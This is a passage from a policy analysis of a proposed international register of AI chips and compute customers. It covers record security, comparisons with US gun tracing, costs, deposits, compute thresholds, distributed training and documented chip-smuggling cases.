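Encryption makes the remaining entries unreadable without a key. It protects a stolen disk or backup, but an attacker with an administrator's password may see whatever the administrator sees, so encryption might not have helped AU10TIX. Hashing replaces an entry with a fixed-length code that nobody can turn directly back into the original, but an attacker can hash guesses until one matches. An American company's tax number has nine digits, so an ordinary graphics card can hash every possible number, at most a billion, in under a minute. Mixing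 a secret key into each hash, as providers would when comparing customer lists, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

A tamper-evident log exposes changes to old entries. Each new entry includes a hash of the one before it, so altering one would change every later hash. If the register sends the latest hash to several outside bodies each day, its own staff can't change old entries unnoticed. The log can't show that an entry was false when somebody made it. Deletion is also difficult, because removing an old entry breaks the chain. One solution is to put only keyed hashes in the log and store the data elsewhere, where staff can delete it. The log should record lookups as well as changes, so that an inspector can ask why an employee opened a competitor's file.

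The most sensitive files can require several people to open them. Suppose the key is a number, marked as a height on the vertical axis of a graph. A computer draws a straight line through that point at a random slope and gives each keyholder a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but any two points fix the line and so reveal the key. With a parabola instead of a line, it takes three. (Real systems do this with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock.)

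If five bodies each hold a share of the key and any three can open the file, a thief has to compromise three of them. If each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that a thief gets three or more is about 0.1%. The risk would be higher if all five used the same vulnerable software, because one flaw could expose them all. Requiring all five shares would make theft harder, but if each body were unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others, the file would be unavailable 23% of the time. Anyone who opens a file can copy it, so the keyholders should unlock one record at a time.

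Governments that don't trust each other could use a related method, cryptographic escrow, which researchers have proposed for North Korea's nuclear declarations. A country hands over its full declaration in locked form and unlocks parts of it as inspections proceed. It can't change the declaration later, and the other side doesn't get a full list of targets at the start. A country could use the same method to commit to a list of its data centres before inspectors chose which to visit.

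### American gun records

American gun law has used a more drastic form of separation for nearly 60 years. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, licensed dealers record each buyer and keep the files on their own premises. To trace a gun in a criminal investigation, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) starts with the serial number and asks the manufacturer which distributor bought the gun, then asks the distributor which shop bought it, and so on to the first retail buyer. *Firearms Data* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, explains how Congress kept these files from becoming a central register. In 1978 ATF proposed that dealers report most sales every quarter, without the names of retail buyers. Even that raised fears of a register, and Congress has barred ATF from spending money on centralising dealers' records ever since.

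Gun dealers who close without a successor must send their records to ATF, which had about 1.3 billion images of such records in June 2025, according to ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). ATF staff can't search the images by name or by the text on the page. When a dealer sends a searchable electronic file, ATF converts it into images that aren't searchable.

This makes tracing slow. Routine traces take seven to ten days on average, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center*, although a dealer must answer each request within 24 hours. An ATF official told NBC Chicago that traces used to take four to seven days, and blamed the growing number of requests and closed dealers' records. ATF handled nearly 655,000 requests in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Fact Sheet*. Many traces also fail. In 2015, ATF identified a retail dealer or buyer in about 68% of the traces it completed.

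Much of this delay comes from paper records, which a chip registry could avoid. Many gun manufacturers, importers and wholesalers already let ATF query their electronic records remotely at any hour, but only by serial number, and the data stays with the company. In 2015 this system contributed to about 35% of completed traces. If every chip seller and neocloud offered the same kind of query, an investigator with a chip from Shenzhen could trace it through five companies in minutes.

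The more serious drawback is that a trace has to start with a serial number. Police tracing a gun usually have it, but an investigator who suspects a customer of renting 700 H100s from each of ten providers may have no chip. Finding that customer requires searching all ten providers' records by name, the kind of search the gun rules exist to prevent. Leaving the files with dealers therefore suits tracing smuggled chips but works poorly for adding up a developer's compute. A compromise would leave most files with the companies and centralise only the bookings of customers near a threshold.

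Somebody also has to check that legal limits are followed. GAO audited four of ATF's data systems at the request of members of Congress and found that two had not always complied with the ban on centralising records. ATF had cancelled one of the two in 2009 but didn't delete its data until March 2016. A technical defect let agents see more buyers' details than ATF policy allowed, and another system contained more than 10,000 names that ATF hadn't consistently deleted within the required two years. A compute register would need regular audits that don't depend on such requests.

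Even good audits may not reassure everyone. In *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, published on a website run by the gun-control group Everytown, Parsons (2026) complains that gun groups still fear a gun register, although four federal provisions forbid one. Partly to answer those fears, ATF proposed in May 2026 to delete most records after 20 or 30 years. A 20-year limit would have prevented roughly 50,000 of the successful traces in 2024, or about 11%, and a 30-year limit about 29,000.

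ATF can estimate what investigators would lose if old gun records were deleted, because it has decades of data on the age of guns when police recover them. Nobody has comparable data for diverted chips. Until someone does, a chip's history should stay on file for as long as the chip might still work, with the deletion date counted from its certified destruction. Copies of an owner's passport could be deleted much sooner.

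### When the register is down or wrong

A register that works 99.9% of the time is still unavailable for almost nine hours a year. During those hours, a seller or provider must either wait for an answer or go ahead without one.

A chip seller does better to wait until the register is back, because a bad sale can't be undone and the buyer will hardly notice a day's delay. A cloud provider, by contrast, can end a rental once the register is back. If the Singapore start-up got its 1,000 H100s a day before anyone verified it, it could do only about 1/3,000 of the computing that would trigger the fuller customer check. Keeping the chips idle for that day would cost the provider $108,000 at Nebius's price. The start-up couldn't train a leading model in a day, but it could misuse one that was already trained.

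If the register goes down, existing customers should keep their access, and small new customers could start under a temporary limit. Very large new orders should wait until it is restored. Attackers would then have less to gain from disabling the register, because doing so would neither stop the cloud market nor open it to everyone. Providers would still need a BIS licence during an outage wherever the law requires one.

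During short outages, providers could rely on a signed copy of each customer's last approval, valid for perhaps three days, but they would not know if a checker had withdrawn that approval in the meantime.

A wrong entry is harder to deal with than an outage, because the customer may be the only one who notices it. Suppose a checker refuses a start-up because its director shares a name and birthday with someone under sanctions. A licence should guarantee the start-up a right of appeal, but the start-up also needs to know which organisation made the entry. Otherwise the provider will blame the checker, the checker will blame the sanctions list, and the error will remain. The organisation that made the entry should have to prove or withdraw it by a deadline. If the suspected problem is minor, the start-up could keep a small amount of compute in the meantime.

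Deletion dates have to leave time for appeals. The FBI keeps information from a gun buyer's background check for up to 90 days while it resolves a delayed result, and ATF has proposed that dealers keep the forms from checks on private sales for at least as long. If a compute checker deleted its copy of a customer's passport after seven days and refused the customer on the eighth, its appeal staff would have nothing to review. The seven days should start only when the customer is approved or the time for an appeal runs out.

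The correction also has to reach every provider that saw the mistake. If a provider downloaded the start-up's file on Monday and the checker corrects it on Tuesday, the provider may keep refusing the start-up. The log of lookups shows who opened the file, so the register can send each of them the corrected version.

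## Who would pay, and how much?

Guarding the files, hearing appeals and inspecting chips all cost money. Under the assumptions below, a register of 10 million AI chips might cost between $2 and $17 per chip a year. That is a tiny share of the hardware's price but would use a large part of BIS's budget, so who pays matters more than the amount.

### What a register might cost

BIS's spending plans suggest what staff would cost. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Kessler (2026) asked Congress for $11.7 million to add 38 engineers and technical experts, or about $308,000 a post. Inspectors cost more. BIS wants $151.9 million for 290 new agents and about 40 more officers overseas, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. This is about $460,000 a post, or $524,000 if the 290 include the overseas officers.

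In fiscal year 2025, BIS carried out 1,840 checks on exported goods and their users, and its overseas officers did about 88% of them, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. With the current 25 officers, that comes to about 65 checks each.

The estimate below rounds these figures and applies them to 10 million chips. The numbers of office staff and the computing costs are guesses.

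| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff, at $300,000 each | 40 ($12 million) | 100 ($30 million) | 200 ($60 million) |
| Physical checks a year | 500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Inspectors, at $500,000 each | 8 ($4 million) | 77 ($38.5 million) | 154 ($77 million) |
| Computers, security and audits | $5 million | $15 million | $30 million |
| Total a year | $21 million | $83.5 million | $167 million |
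| Cost per chip a year | $2.10 | $8.35 | $16.70 |

The middle case uses the inspection rate that Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023, one check a year for every 2,000 chips. The low case relies mostly on timed replies. Mailing chips in for inspection would make each check cheaper than estimated here.

Keeping a chip on the register for ten years would cost about $84 in the middle case, or 0.2% of the price of a $40,000 chip. A smaller register would cost more per chip because it would still need most of the office staff and computers. With one million chips, the middle case comes to about $49 per chip a year, or $49 million in total. These figures exclude the first census of existing chips and the time owners would spend on reports.

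Customer checks could easily cost more than the register. Suppose 10,000 companies a year apply for compute, and 1,000 of them need the fuller check at $50,000 each, which is in line with Swift's estimate for banks. If the rest get a light check at $500 each, the total is about $55 million a year. Giving every company the fuller check would cost $500 million. Limiting the number of fuller checks would save far more than cutting the register's staff.

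### Where the money could come from

| Source | Who bears the cost | Effect on the checker | Exposure to politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per chip | Chip buyers, through higher prices | Little reason to be lenient | Chip designers may lobby to cut the fee |
| Licence fee on intermediaries | Intermediaries, and then their clients | The authority loses income if it revokes a licence | Officials could use the fee to put pressure on a checker |
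| Charge per customer check | Customers or providers | Strong reason to be lenient if the payer chooses the checker | Low |
| Public funds | Taxpayers | No client to please | High, since legislators set the budget |
| Refundable deposit | Chip owners, who lose the use of the money | Forfeited deposits may tempt it to be harsh | A government may want to spend the pot |

A fee per chip suits the register best. The manufacturer would pay it at enrolment, before anyone knows whether the chip will go missing, so the register's staff would gain nothing by overlooking a diversion. If sales halved, however, the register would lose half its income and still have to follow all the chips already in use, so it would need a reserve. The law should fix the fee so that Nvidia, which would pay much of the total, couldn't bargain over it.

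Licence fees can discourage an authority from revoking licences. If its only income is $4 million a year from each of five intermediaries, revoking one licence costs it a fifth of that income. Charging each intermediary by the number of customers it checks would mostly solve this, because a closed intermediary's customers would move to another, which would then pay the fees for checking them.

A fee for each check should be due in advance and be the same whether the customer passes or fails. That removes the direct reward for approval, but a checker would still have a reason to approve customers because it would want repeat business from the provider that hired it.

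Fines are another possible source. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new BIS agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). He estimated that an agent brings in three to ten times their cost. But income from fines is unreliable. BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and one later settlement, with the equipment maker Applied Materials, was for $252 million. A checker that kept the fines would also have a reason to pursue rich companies with careless paperwork and ignore a shell company with an empty bank account, even if that company had sent 2,000 chips to China.

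### The deposit

OHGOOD would use a refundable deposit to encourage companies to keep their register entries accurate. The manufacturer would pay 5% of the chip's price, and the register would return the money in five equal yearly instalments to whoever owned the chip at the time. OHGOOD offers these numbers only as an example.

The deposit on a $40,000 chip is $2,000, repaid at $400 a year. With 100,000 chips, the register would hold $200 million at the start, $160 million after the first repayment, and nothing after the fifth. If another 100,000 chips were registered every year, the balance would level off at about $600 million just after each year's deposits came in. A body holding that much money needs outside auditors and a rule that keeps the deposits separate from its own budget.

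Interest on the deposits could pay for the register. At 4%, the first 100,000 deposits would earn about $24 million over five years, or $240 per chip. The middle estimate of the register's cost over that period is about $42 per chip. Owners would bear a larger cost, though, because the manufacturer would presumably add the deposit to the price. A neocloud that borrows at 8% would lose about $400 per chip while waiting for its refunds. A plain fee of $84 per chip would cover the register for ten years, so the deposit is worth having only if it changes how owners behave.

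The refunds would probably get honest but careless owners to keep their records up to date. A company with 10,000 chips would receive $4 million a year for doing so, which is enough to justify making someone responsible for the records. Second-hand buyers would also have a reason to register, since a chip sold after two years comes with $1,200 in future refunds that they can collect only if they do.

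Smugglers have much more money at stake. The Chinese company that obtained 2,400 H100s through Malaysia placed an order worth $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. That is $10,000 more than the price in OHGOOD's example, and about $19,000 more than the draft treaty's figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s implies. Some of the difference may have paid for servers or the broker's services. If all of it was a premium for smuggling, losing the whole $2,000 deposit would take away only 10% to 20% of that premium. Cancelling out a $10,000 premium would take a deposit of 25% of OHGOOD's $40,000 price, and the smuggler would have to be certain of losing it. Deposits of that size on 100,000 chips would tie up $1 billion.

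A smuggler might not lose the deposit at all if the register paid refunds based on paperwork. The Malaysian shell company could have collected $960,000 a year for chips that were in China. The register should pay only after each chip has sent a signed and timed reply from its recorded location. A missed claim would then warn the register that the chip had gone, which is probably more useful than the money. With yearly instalments, the warning could come almost a year late. Refunding $100 every three months would reveal the loss sooner at no extra cost to the owner.

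OHGOOD points out that a deposit would be easier to introduce than a treaty because only the manufacturers have to agree to it. It also concedes that the deposit would raise the capital a start-up needs to buy chips and could leave more power with the largest AI companies. A start-up buying 1,000 chips would need an extra $2 million.

### Public money

A register run by BIS wouldn't have to please any company, but it would depend on Congress for funding. Convergence Analysis pointed out in 2024 that a president could order BIS to create a register but typically couldn't fund it without Congress.

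BIS has a budget of $235 million for fiscal year 2026 and asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Most of the increase would go to enforcement, which would grow from 299 to 669 positions. Kessler told Congress that the enforcement staff have more cases and leads than they can handle. The middle estimate for a register is more than a third of the 2026 budget.

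Congress may not fund the request in full. For 2026, BIS asked for $303 million (*Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025) and got $68 million less. A Senate draft dated 12 November 2026 would give BIS about $414 million for 2027 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026), but Congress hasn't passed it. The government is running on temporary funding that expires on 11 December. Congress will most likely extend existing funding levels into February or March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026), so BIS could spend about half the fiscal year on its old budget. If the extension fails, the government faces its third funding lapse of 2026, and a compute register that closed during a shutdown would hold up every sale that needed its approval.

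Even the full request would leave BIS short of inspectors. It would raise the number of overseas officers from 25 to 65. At 65 checks each, they could do about 4,200 a year, fewer than the 5,000 in the middle estimate, and they also have to check every other kind of controlled export. GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, but that the agency hadn't assessed how many staff it would need in the long term. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) suggests placing intelligence specialists alongside BIS's staff. That would help BIS decide which companies to investigate, but it would still need people to visit them.

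Congress could also let BIS charge for the register. The Senate draft already lets BIS keep payments for materials and services it provides, and includes an estimated $12 million in fees to be raised by another Commerce Department agency, the International Trade Administration. A compulsory charge on every AI chip would probably need clearer authority than that. The charge would protect the register from yearly budget fights only if the law let BIS spend the money without waiting for a new budget.

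### Why sharing checks was hard for banks

Singapore's banks tried to replace the customer checks that each of them repeated with a shared one, but stopped in 2018. Menon (2018), then head of the country's central bank, explained in *Singapore FinTech* that the system would have cost more than it saved. Singapore had largely solved the problem for individuals, who could let a bank download their details from government databases, but found companies far more complex. A shared check for compute providers may face the same difficulty, because their most important customers are also companies.

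The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Industry Banking KYC Utility Project* blames the expense of bringing different banks together and the ambition of building one system for every type of client, and suggests starting smaller. Participants' needs also differed widely, which lengthened the work, according to Asian Private Banker's *Stakeholders' "widely divergent" needs were a challenge for halted KYC project*. Connecting the system to the banks' own software would have taken more than a third of the budget, according to IBS Intelligence's *The rise of the KYC Utility*. That article is by the head of a company that sells KYC software, but the figure comes from the banks' own report.

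Six Nordic banks got further, setting up a joint company, later named Invidem, to check large and medium-sized businesses. Nordea's *The collaboration of six Nordic banks results in a joint KYC company* (2019) announced that the European Commission had approved the company, which was preparing to launch in 2020. Invidem opened in September 2021 and won its first client from outside the founding group in April 2022, according to The Paypers' *Bank-founded KYC service Invidem gets its first non-owner client in the Nordics*. Its founders first had to agree on a standard way to handle customer data, which Vixio's *KYC Utilities* calls costly and difficult. Vixio also quotes an estimate that sharing records can save up to half the cost of collecting KYC data, but considers such calculations tenuous.

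Compute has an advantage here because many providers are only now building their customer checks, so they could agree on a format before each has an expensive system of its own. The November 2026 rule makes agreement less likely, because each chip seller may ask a data centre different questions. BIS could prevent much of this variation by publishing one standard form.

The savings are less certain, because they depend on how many customers use more than one provider. Suppose 1,000 large customers each need a $50,000 check. If they use three providers on average, a shared file could avoid up to 2,000 repeat checks, worth $100 million. At an average of 1.2 providers, it could avoid only 200, worth $10 million. A system that cost $30 million a year would pay for itself in the first case but not in the second. Singapore's system would also have cost more than it saved.

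A government could still require the system in the second case, because its main purpose would be to detect training runs split between providers, and saving providers money would be secondary. The system would then need a law or a subsidy to keep it running. A voluntary venture would be wise to follow the Singapore banks' advice and start with the few customers near the compute threshold.

### Small providers and researchers

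Many of these costs hardly change with the size of a company. A neocloud with 1,000 H100s, all rented out for a year at Nebius's October 2026 price, would take in about $39 million. Spending $500,000 on two compliance officers, software and legal advice would take 1.3% of that revenue. For a provider with 100 H100s, the same spending would take 13%, which could easily equal its whole profit.

Small firms also lose more when the rules are unclear. Powers (2026) warns in *Mind the Gap* that BIS now emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. Mondaq's article on the 2027 request mentions reports that BIS told its licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. A hyperscaler can pay lawyers to work out what BIS probably wants, but a provider with 20 employees may turn away any customer with a foreign owner.

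A university would find the deposit more awkward than a fee. A laboratory that bought 64 H100s would pay $128,000 in deposits. If its research grant lasted three years, about $51,000 of that would come back after the grant ended. A one-off fee of $84 per chip would cost the same laboratory about $5,400.

One answer is to waive the fee and deposit on the first 100 chips that any owner holds, while still recording the chips. The waiver should apply to everyone, including Microsoft, so that buying the 101st chip would add only one fee. If owners lost the entire waiver on reaching 101 chips, they would have a reason to stop at 100 or set up a second company. The register should count chips by beneficial owner, so that an owner can't use shell companies to get extra waivers.

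The fee could also subsidise customer checks. An extra dollar a year on each of 10 million chips would pay for 200 full checks a year at $50,000 each. The licensing authority could give these to small companies and universities that need a large amount of compute for the first time. It could also choose the checker, so that customers don't use the subsidy to hire the most lenient one.

Some small providers need little help with the November 2026 rule. A provider with 500 H100s at a single unlinked site has too few chips to reach the 12 million TPP limit, and its suppliers could confirm this by counting them. It would still have to keep any Chinese customer within the older 50% limit.

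## What if the items are cheap, easy to move or easy to copy?

A provider with 500 H100s is below the 12 million TPP limit today. If chips keep getting cheaper at their recent pace, the same budget will buy nearly five times as much computing power in five years, enough to put the provider well over the limit. Chips are also small enough to carry out of a warehouse in unmarked boxes, and anyone with the right access can copy a serial number, a login or a trained model.

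### Falling prices

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* prices an H100 at $25,000 in 2026 and uses an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing power each year as the year before. At that price, the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would cost $400,000. If the trend continues, the same computing power will cost about $83,000 in five years and $17,000 in ten.

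*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the limit at a TPP of 253,184, which is exactly the total for two servers with eight H100s each. Newer chips already make the limit easier to cross. One server with eight B200s, from the Nvidia generation after the H100, has a TPP of 288,000.

A lower threshold covers many more owners. Epoch AI's estimates can be used to calculate the maximum number, though they don't count the smaller owners. Five companies owned about 71% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, which leaves about 5.8 million for everyone else. The table shows how many other owners there could be if each had just enough chips to reach the threshold.

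| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Price of that many H100s | Most owners it could cover, besides the five largest |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $250 million | 580 |
| 1,000 | $25 million | 5,800 |
| 100 | $2.5 million | 58,000 |
| 16 | $400,000 | 362,500 |

The true numbers are lower because many owners have far more than the minimum. Even so, a low threshold could be expensive. At $500 per light check, checking 5,800 owners would cost $2.9 million, and checking 362,500 would cost about $181 million.

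Proposals differ widely in how many organisations they would involve. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Scher and Thiergart discuss registering data centres that draw more than one megawatt, enough to power about 1,000 H100s. That would probably cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites, including some that have no AI chips but could install them later.

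Better training methods weaken compute thresholds faster than cheaper chips do. By one estimate, which the 2026 paper on distributed training also uses, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. The Singapore start-up's 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, though, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would need only about 4 × 10^24 three years later, and the start-up could train it in under four months.

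Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want a panel of experts to revise thresholds regularly and regulators to have the power to act quickly. Their example is the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change its FLOP threshold without a full vote in Parliament. They would adjust the threshold whenever a model used less compute to match earlier performance on a broad set of tests.

Aarne and Petrie are less worried about this erosion. They argue that better methods also help the developers with the most compute, who will stay ahead and can use their models to build defences against weaker models. On this view, a register needs to cover only the leading developers, and its threshold could rise over time.

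Which of them is right depends on what the register is for. If governments want to know who is training the most capable models, the threshold can rise with the industry. If they want to keep a particular dangerous ability out of most people's hands, it has to fall. A threshold that started at 1,000 H100-equivalents and fell by a factor of three each year would reach 37 after three years. At today's stock of chips, it could then cover up to 157,000 owners, and the register would be a very different organisation from the one companies had agreed to.

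### Old chips and gaming cards

Older chips are good substitutes for many purposes. The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, costs about $7,000 according to the same 2026 price list. Epoch AI counts 400 A100s as equivalent to 126 H100s, so an H100's worth of A100s costs about $22,000, slightly less than an H100. The buyer needs more space and electricity, but the saving on hardware offsets some of that expense.

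Most of the older stock also lacks the features that would make a register hard to cheat. Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper GPUs and three million Blackwells by October 2025, according to Epoch AI. Fleet Intelligence doesn't check signed statements from Hoppers, which make up more than half of the total.

Gaming cards are harder to deal with because most of their owners are private individuals. Aarne and Petrie note that Nvidia's best gaming cards aren't dramatically slower at AI work than its data-centre chips and may be better value. They would still exempt gaming cards, because large companies already avoid building clusters from them for legal and practical reasons, and inspectors or intelligence agencies would probably notice one that tried. A buyer would also need such a large share of all the cards on sale that distributors would almost certainly notice.

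If that proved too optimistic, officials could ask distributors to document a random sample of sales to ordinary consumers. Governments could also put a small tax on cards that can run any software or have very fast networking, but not on machines such as games consoles. Most gamers would lose little, while somebody collecting cards for a cluster would have fewer suitable ones to buy.

Aarne and Petrie accept that exempt cards would give criminals a small amount of compute, enough to adjust or run an existing model. They think the danger is limited as long as the most powerful models stay on protected hardware. The exemption therefore depends on companies keeping their models secret, which a register can't ensure.

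### Training spread over many sites

The case for a high threshold also assumes that a developer has to gather its chips in one place. The 2026 paper on distributed training analyzes a scenario in which a developer instead splits a run between many small sites connected by ordinary broadband. Each site stays below the draft treaty's limit, the strictest in the literature. The sites train separate copies of a model and occasionally exchange compressed updates to synchronize the copies.

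According to the model, such a run could exceed every training threshold now in law or under discussion. It would be wasteful, because the copies drift apart between exchanges, usually more so with more sites. In one comparison, the hardware cost about three times as much as it would for a single cluster, and costs rose steeply for the largest models. The exact figures are uncertain. The largest published run of this kind trained a model with about 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), using roughly a hundredth of the compute that the paper projects to be feasible.

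Splitting a training run across smaller sites weakens any scheme that registers only large sites, but it strengthens the case for tracking individual chips. A split run needs more chips than a single cluster would, and if a register covers nearly all chips, a developer trying to avoid it has to find that many unregistered ones. With location checks, the registry's staff might also notice many chips failing to respond at about the same time. The paper rates a chip registry with location verification as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states.

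"Nearly all" has to mean a very high share, though. A register that covered 97% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would still miss 600,000, which is plenty for a determined government. Older chips are a particular problem because a developer can mix them with newer ones in the same run. If the older chips can't report their location, a developer might add them to a registered cluster and pass a training threshold without anyone noticing.

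The paper also recommends a limit on memory, because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A site full of them could train a much larger model than is typical for its speed. The draft treaty now covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if the cluster is below the limit on speed. The paper estimates that the memory limit forces an evader to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and raises the cost of one mid-sized example by roughly half.

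A project with more sites has more technicians, landlords and suppliers who might report it. This makes rewards for informants more valuable, and they work even for chips with no tracking features. In 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would reward reports of chip smuggling. It doesn't cover secret training runs, so the paper proposes a parallel programme for them.

### How many chips have been smuggled?

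Grunewald and Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They did not count known cases but used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range of plausible totals.

The main route in the model runs through shell companies that buy from resellers outside China. The model calculates the total by multiplying the number of vendors in China by what each one sells. Journalists had found about 70 vendors advertising banned Nvidia chips and verified 25, so the model mostly uses between 38 and 150 vendors. It assumes each sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of the two ranges give about 75 vendors selling 130 chips a month each, or roughly 118,000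 chips a year in total.

The sales figure is the weakest part of the estimate. Press reports implied that each vendor sold only about 200 chips a year on average, which is the bottom of the assumed range and would give a total of about 15,000. Grunewald and Fist allowed for much more because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips and servers. Some sellers stated how much stock they had, and those figures implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though some listings were probably fake and the largest sellers may not advertise.

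The other route they considered was through real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, which would buy tens of thousands of chips directly and send at least 40% of them on to China. They gave only a 20% chance that smugglers were using both routes.

Later evidence suggests that it was more important than they expected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts about 282,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations from 2024 and 2025. Two cases that fit the second route, involving customers of Supermicro and the Singapore company Megaspeed, make up 89% of that total. Neither has been proved in full, and big cases are more likely to attract reporters and prosecutors.

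Epoch AI then estimates how much smuggling went undetected, and separately estimates sales inside China from the number of vendors. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. For 2024 alone, its median is 169,000 chips, close to Grunewald and Fist's. Epoch AI borrowed part of their model, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is about a quarter, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

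The median estimate of smuggled compute is about 3% of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's. This implies that China had just under 2 million H100-equivalents, not much more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using. Smuggling has therefore substantially weakened the export controls without making them useless.

### Where would a register have shown the loss?

The Supermicro case is the largest to reach court. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user. A logistics firm repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The conspirators allegedly used non-working replicas in an August 2025 audit in which Supermicro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers,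 according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Before a later government inspection, a security camera filmed two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

One of the three defendants, a broker, has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Another, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third is still at large. Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro.

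OHGOOD's rule that the buyer must confirm each sale wouldn't have helped, since the buyer was allegedly part of the scheme. The first entry to fail would have been the one for installation, because none of the chips would have signed from the buyer's data centre. Checking the buyer's electricity capacity could have raised suspicion even earlier. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company, and reports that officials believed it lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space those servers needed. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres.

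Nvidia disputes that this was a warning sign, arguing that start-ups in friendly countries often buy servers before they have space for them and use the servers to raise money for a building. That may be true of many honest companies, but a register could still require a site and an installation date before each sale and hold back the next order until the chips were at that site.

Other cases would have come to light at different points. Prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), one order of 27 H100 servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then allegedly to China. In a Florida case, the alleged buyer was Janford Realtor, a property firm that had never completed a property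 deal. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* also reports that prosecutors in Taiwan have indicted nine people and say 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips reached China.

Megaspeed is under criminal investigation, but the government has announced no charges against it, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Epoch AI cites reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies diverting chips, and the gap may have an innocent explanation, given Nvidia's later count at those sites.

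| Case | Alleged or suspected diversion | First check likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Buyer in Thailand sent servers on to China | Power capacity before the sale, or signatures at installation |
| Lui | Servers went through Malaysia and Singapore | Buyer's confirmation if the named customer was real, otherwise installation |
| Janford Realtor | Property firm bought GPUs for China | Customer check before the sale |
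| Megaspeed | About 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for at one point | Comparison of imports with signed replies |

The last three checks in the table might not have stopped the first shipment. In the Supermicro case, at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Grunewald and Fist would give owners a month after shipment to prove where their chips were, so all of those servers could have left before the first deadline. But the scheme lasted much longer than a month. If the seller had refused new orders until the owner had proved where the chips in the previous order were, the smugglers might have obtained only one large order.

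A more careful smuggler would install the chips first, as the Chinese company did with its 2,400 H100s in Malaysia, and move them after the chips had signed. The register would not show the loss until the next routine location check, so the interval between checks would largely determine how far the chips could travel before anyone looked for them.

Some diversion starts inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned companies in America leasing or selling advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Grunewald and Fist's draft reporting rule would not cover a sale within the United States to an American subsidiary of a Chinese company, unless it treated the parent as the buyer. A complete register would record that first sale and the beneficial owner, giving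 investigators an earlier warning.

### Copied serial numbers

Mobile phone registers rely on an identifier that people can copy. Every phone has a 15-digit number, called an IMEI, which it sends to the network when it connects. If someone steals the phone, the owner's operator can put the number on a blocklist. The GSMA, a trade association of mobile operators, runs a shared list so that other networks can refuse the phone too.

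The network has no secret key for checking a phone's IMEI, so a thief who can alter the phone's software can change the number. Britain made this a crime in 2002, with a maximum sentence of five years. In 2020, police in the Indian city of Meerut found more than 13,000 phones using the same IMEI. Blocking that number would have cut off thousands of people who had probably bought their phones honestly.

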